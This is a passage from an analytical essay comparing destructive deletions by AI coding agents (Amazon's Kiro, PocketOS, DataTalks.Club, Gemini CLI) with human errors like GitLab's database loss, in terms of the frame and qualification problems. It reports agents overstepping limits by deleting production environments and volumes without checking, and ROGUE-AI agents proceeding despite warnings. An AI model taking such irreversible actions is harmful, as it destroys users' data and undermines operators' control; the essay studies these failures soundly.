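- Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the team assumed that its other backups were sufficient.
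- The secondary was empty too, since the engineers had just wiped it.

GitLab restored its database from a copy that an engineer had made by hand about six hours earlier to test something in staging. The restoration took over 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the database changes made after the copy was made, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

GitLab analyzed the deletion by repeatedly asking "why?" It traced the deletion back to the broken copying, then to the heavy traffic, and finally to a troll who had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, which led the system to start deleting the employee's data. It never asked why the engineer mistook one server for the other. GitLab seems to have regarded this as the sort of mistake people make, and planned to change the command prompt to show more clearly which server someone is using.

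GitLab chose to make mistakes easy to recover from rather than block dangerous commands. It argued that a safer version of `rm` would protect against one way of losing data, but not against disk corruption or many others. McCarthy would have recognised the difficulty of listing everything that can go wrong, and making recovery easy doesn't require a complete list.

The incident shows that a wrong-target deletion can happen without any weakness peculiar to language models. It doesn't show that people make this mistake as often as agents do. It also doesn't refute the recurrence view, since Dennett had already called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". He pointed out that people who carefully plan how to move a piano still run into obstacles they could have foreseen. He suggested that if people rarely paint themselves into corners, it may be because they remember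 stories about others who did and check their progress often, not because they plan well.

### Amazon and its Kiro agent

In December 2025, a customer-facing system at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, went down for 13 hours, which led to a public argument about whether to blame an agent or its permissions. The *Financial Times* reported the outage two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The commentary site Last Week in AWS describes this as a teardown and replacement with CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform.

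Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It added that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

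According to the *Financial Times*, the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error. That seems unfair, because a second reviewer is an obvious remedy for user error too.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was partly about where in the company it had happened.

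Both accounts of the December outage could be right. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same access might have repaired the environment without deleting it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but The Decoder's account of this statement includes no figures.

The public accounts also don't establish what Kiro believed. It may have assumed that no customers were using the environment, or that rebuilding it would take a few minutes. Or it may have expected a long interruption and gone ahead anyway, in which case it had no false belief about the outage. The case is still a good argument for peer review, but it is poor evidence about whether the classical problems have returned.

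Another Amazon case does involve a stale belief. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that one, an agent drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed the agent's advice, apparently without noticing that the information was outdated.

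*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error do more damage than it should have. The engineer was wrong because of the wiki, but so many shoppers noticed because Amazon's systems did too little to limit the damage.

### A walking encyclopedia

An intermediate position draws on what Dennett called the installation problem. A person making a midnight snack, Dennett writes, relies on an enormous number of dull facts, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. AI programs at the time started with none of these facts, so researchers had to work out which ones a program needed and put them into a form it could use.

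Current models learn about shared storage, nightly scripts and failed backups from their training text, which has largely removed the need to write such facts down one by one as axioms. But a model may not use what it has learned. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs," unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

McCarthy objected to this comparison in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), saying that an encyclopedia wouldn't even walk, since an agent needs a mechanism for using its knowledge as well as the knowledge itself. He also wanted "frame problem" to mean only the narrow problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged, which he considered essentially solved by formal default reasoning. For the broader problem of predicting the effects of actions and events, he liked McDermott's name, "the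 prediction problem".

Others use "frame problem" for the broader difficulty. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the problem of explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. An agent that has information about shared volumes but doesn't use it before deleting one has the frame problem by Wheeler's definition, but a different problem by McCarthy's. Some of the disagreement about whether the frame problem has returned is therefore only about terminology.

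Different people have argued for different parts of the intermediate view about language models, so the combined view is a reconstruction. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to answer these old problems meaningfully and consistently, though the test listed the facts in advance. On a personal blog, ezyang (2026) contrasts a "helpful assistant" with an experienced engineer hired to lead a large project. The engineer would begin by reading code and documents, talking to people and doing small starter tasks, while an assistant might ask a few questions and then get to work. If this is right, some agents know how to check but don't, because of the role they have learned to play.

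The best evidence for the intermediate view is that Nakayashiki's agents used the relevant record correctly whenever they opened it, but usually didn't open it. The PocketOS agent's confession also provides some support, although it is unreliable evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The agent listed sensible checks in it, such as reading Railway's documentation, so the model evidently had the relevant general knowledge. Asking a model for these checks before the deletion would be a better test, because an answer given afterwards can draw on what went wrong.

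Agents can also be good at choosing what to look at. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's servers. Somarouthu writes that good investigation means knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first. After one alarm, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. This is a company's account of its own product, and the opening example was presumably a favorable one. Still, it suggests that agents investigate more when investigation is their task. An agent told to tidy a folder or fix a login has less reason to investigate.

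The intermediate view doesn't explain every failure. In the ROGUE-AI reconstructions, some agents kept choosing the harmful step even with a warning directly before it, so they had the relevant fact at the right time.

### The three views and three real cases

The table applies four questions to the main missing condition in each case. The answers are judgements based on the public accounts.

| | Gemini CLI | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
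|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | The destination folder exists | The state file lists only the duplicates | Production doesn't use the volume |
| Could someone have listed it beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could the agent have known? | Probably, although its file tools may not have reached the folder | Yes, from its own history or by printing the state file | Probably, by looking up where the volume was in use |
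| What would a check have cost? | Seconds | Seconds, plus reading a list | Probably a few minutes |
| Would a careful person have made it? | Perhaps not, if `mkdir` gave no error | Yes | Yes, and would have asked before deleting anything |

At first glance, these failures clearly look like ordinary engineering errors. None of the conditions is as strange as McCarthy's hawk, and every check took little effort compared with the loss.

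But the answers in the first row of questions benefit from hindsight. Almost any condition looks easy to list after it has failed, but in practice the list has to be short enough to use. Such a list would certainly include "What is this command about to delete?", which covers DataTalks.Club and most of PocketOS. "Does the folder I just created exist?" is a less obvious entry, because a list that included it would probably also include whether the disk has room and whether any file is open in another program. Gemini CLI's mistake therefore fits the recurrence view better than the others do, even though it seems the most elementary of the three.

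Simple explanations are also easier to publish. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, told Nolan about a less simple case, in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's own systems. The code would have taken down the production database. Conditions like these are specific to one company, so a general checklist is likely to miss them. If such conditions cause many failures, famous incidents will make the problem seem easier than it is.

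The DataTalks.Club incident fits the intermediate view best. The agent already had the facts it needed and only had to connect the archive it had unpacked with the command it was about to run. The PocketOS agent was missing a fact, but it should have been obvious that it needed to check before deleting a volume.

People do worse when the unverified condition is that a backup would survive. Grigorev and Crane both wrongly assumed this, and GitLab's engineers believed they had backups that didn't exist. Evidently, careful people often skip this check, even though it is standard advice.

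### What would tell the views apart

One way to reduce hindsight bias would be to write a checklist from one year's incidents, leave it unchanged, and count how many of the next year's losses it would have prevented. If these are ordinary engineering errors, a page or two should cover nearly all the losses. If the qualification problem is the main cause, the list should miss many, especially where agents have started using unfamiliar tools. If the intermediate view is right, the list should cover most of the losses, and agents should have skipped the relevant items while working even though they can recite them when asked.

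Researchers could also compare reminders by giving one group of agents a general instruction to check its assumptions, telling a second group which assumption to check, and giving a third the missing fact. If agents only lack the habit of checking, the general instruction should help nearly as much as the fact. If they can't work out what to doubt, the general instruction should help little, but naming the assumption should help a lot.

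In TicToc, a general reminder that the environment may change had almost no effect, but in Nakayashiki's experiment, one sentence describing which notes to prefer brought every decision into line with the newer information. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that choosing what to check is a real difficulty. This fits both the intermediate view and Dennett's broad version of the frame problem.

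A trial with people would test the engineering view more directly. Engineers and agents would do the same maintenance jobs with the same permissions, and some jobs would contain a hazard that one command could reveal. If tools and permissions mainly cause the errors, both groups should make similar ones. If people do much better, permissions can't be the whole explanation. The researchers would have to record when people check as well as whether they avoid the hazard, because Dennett suggests that people rely more on frequent small checks than on good plans.

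Some results wouldn't favour any of the views. For example, tested backups outside an agent's reach should reduce permanent losses whether the agent faces an endless list of preconditions, was carelessly configured or fails to think of the right fact in time.
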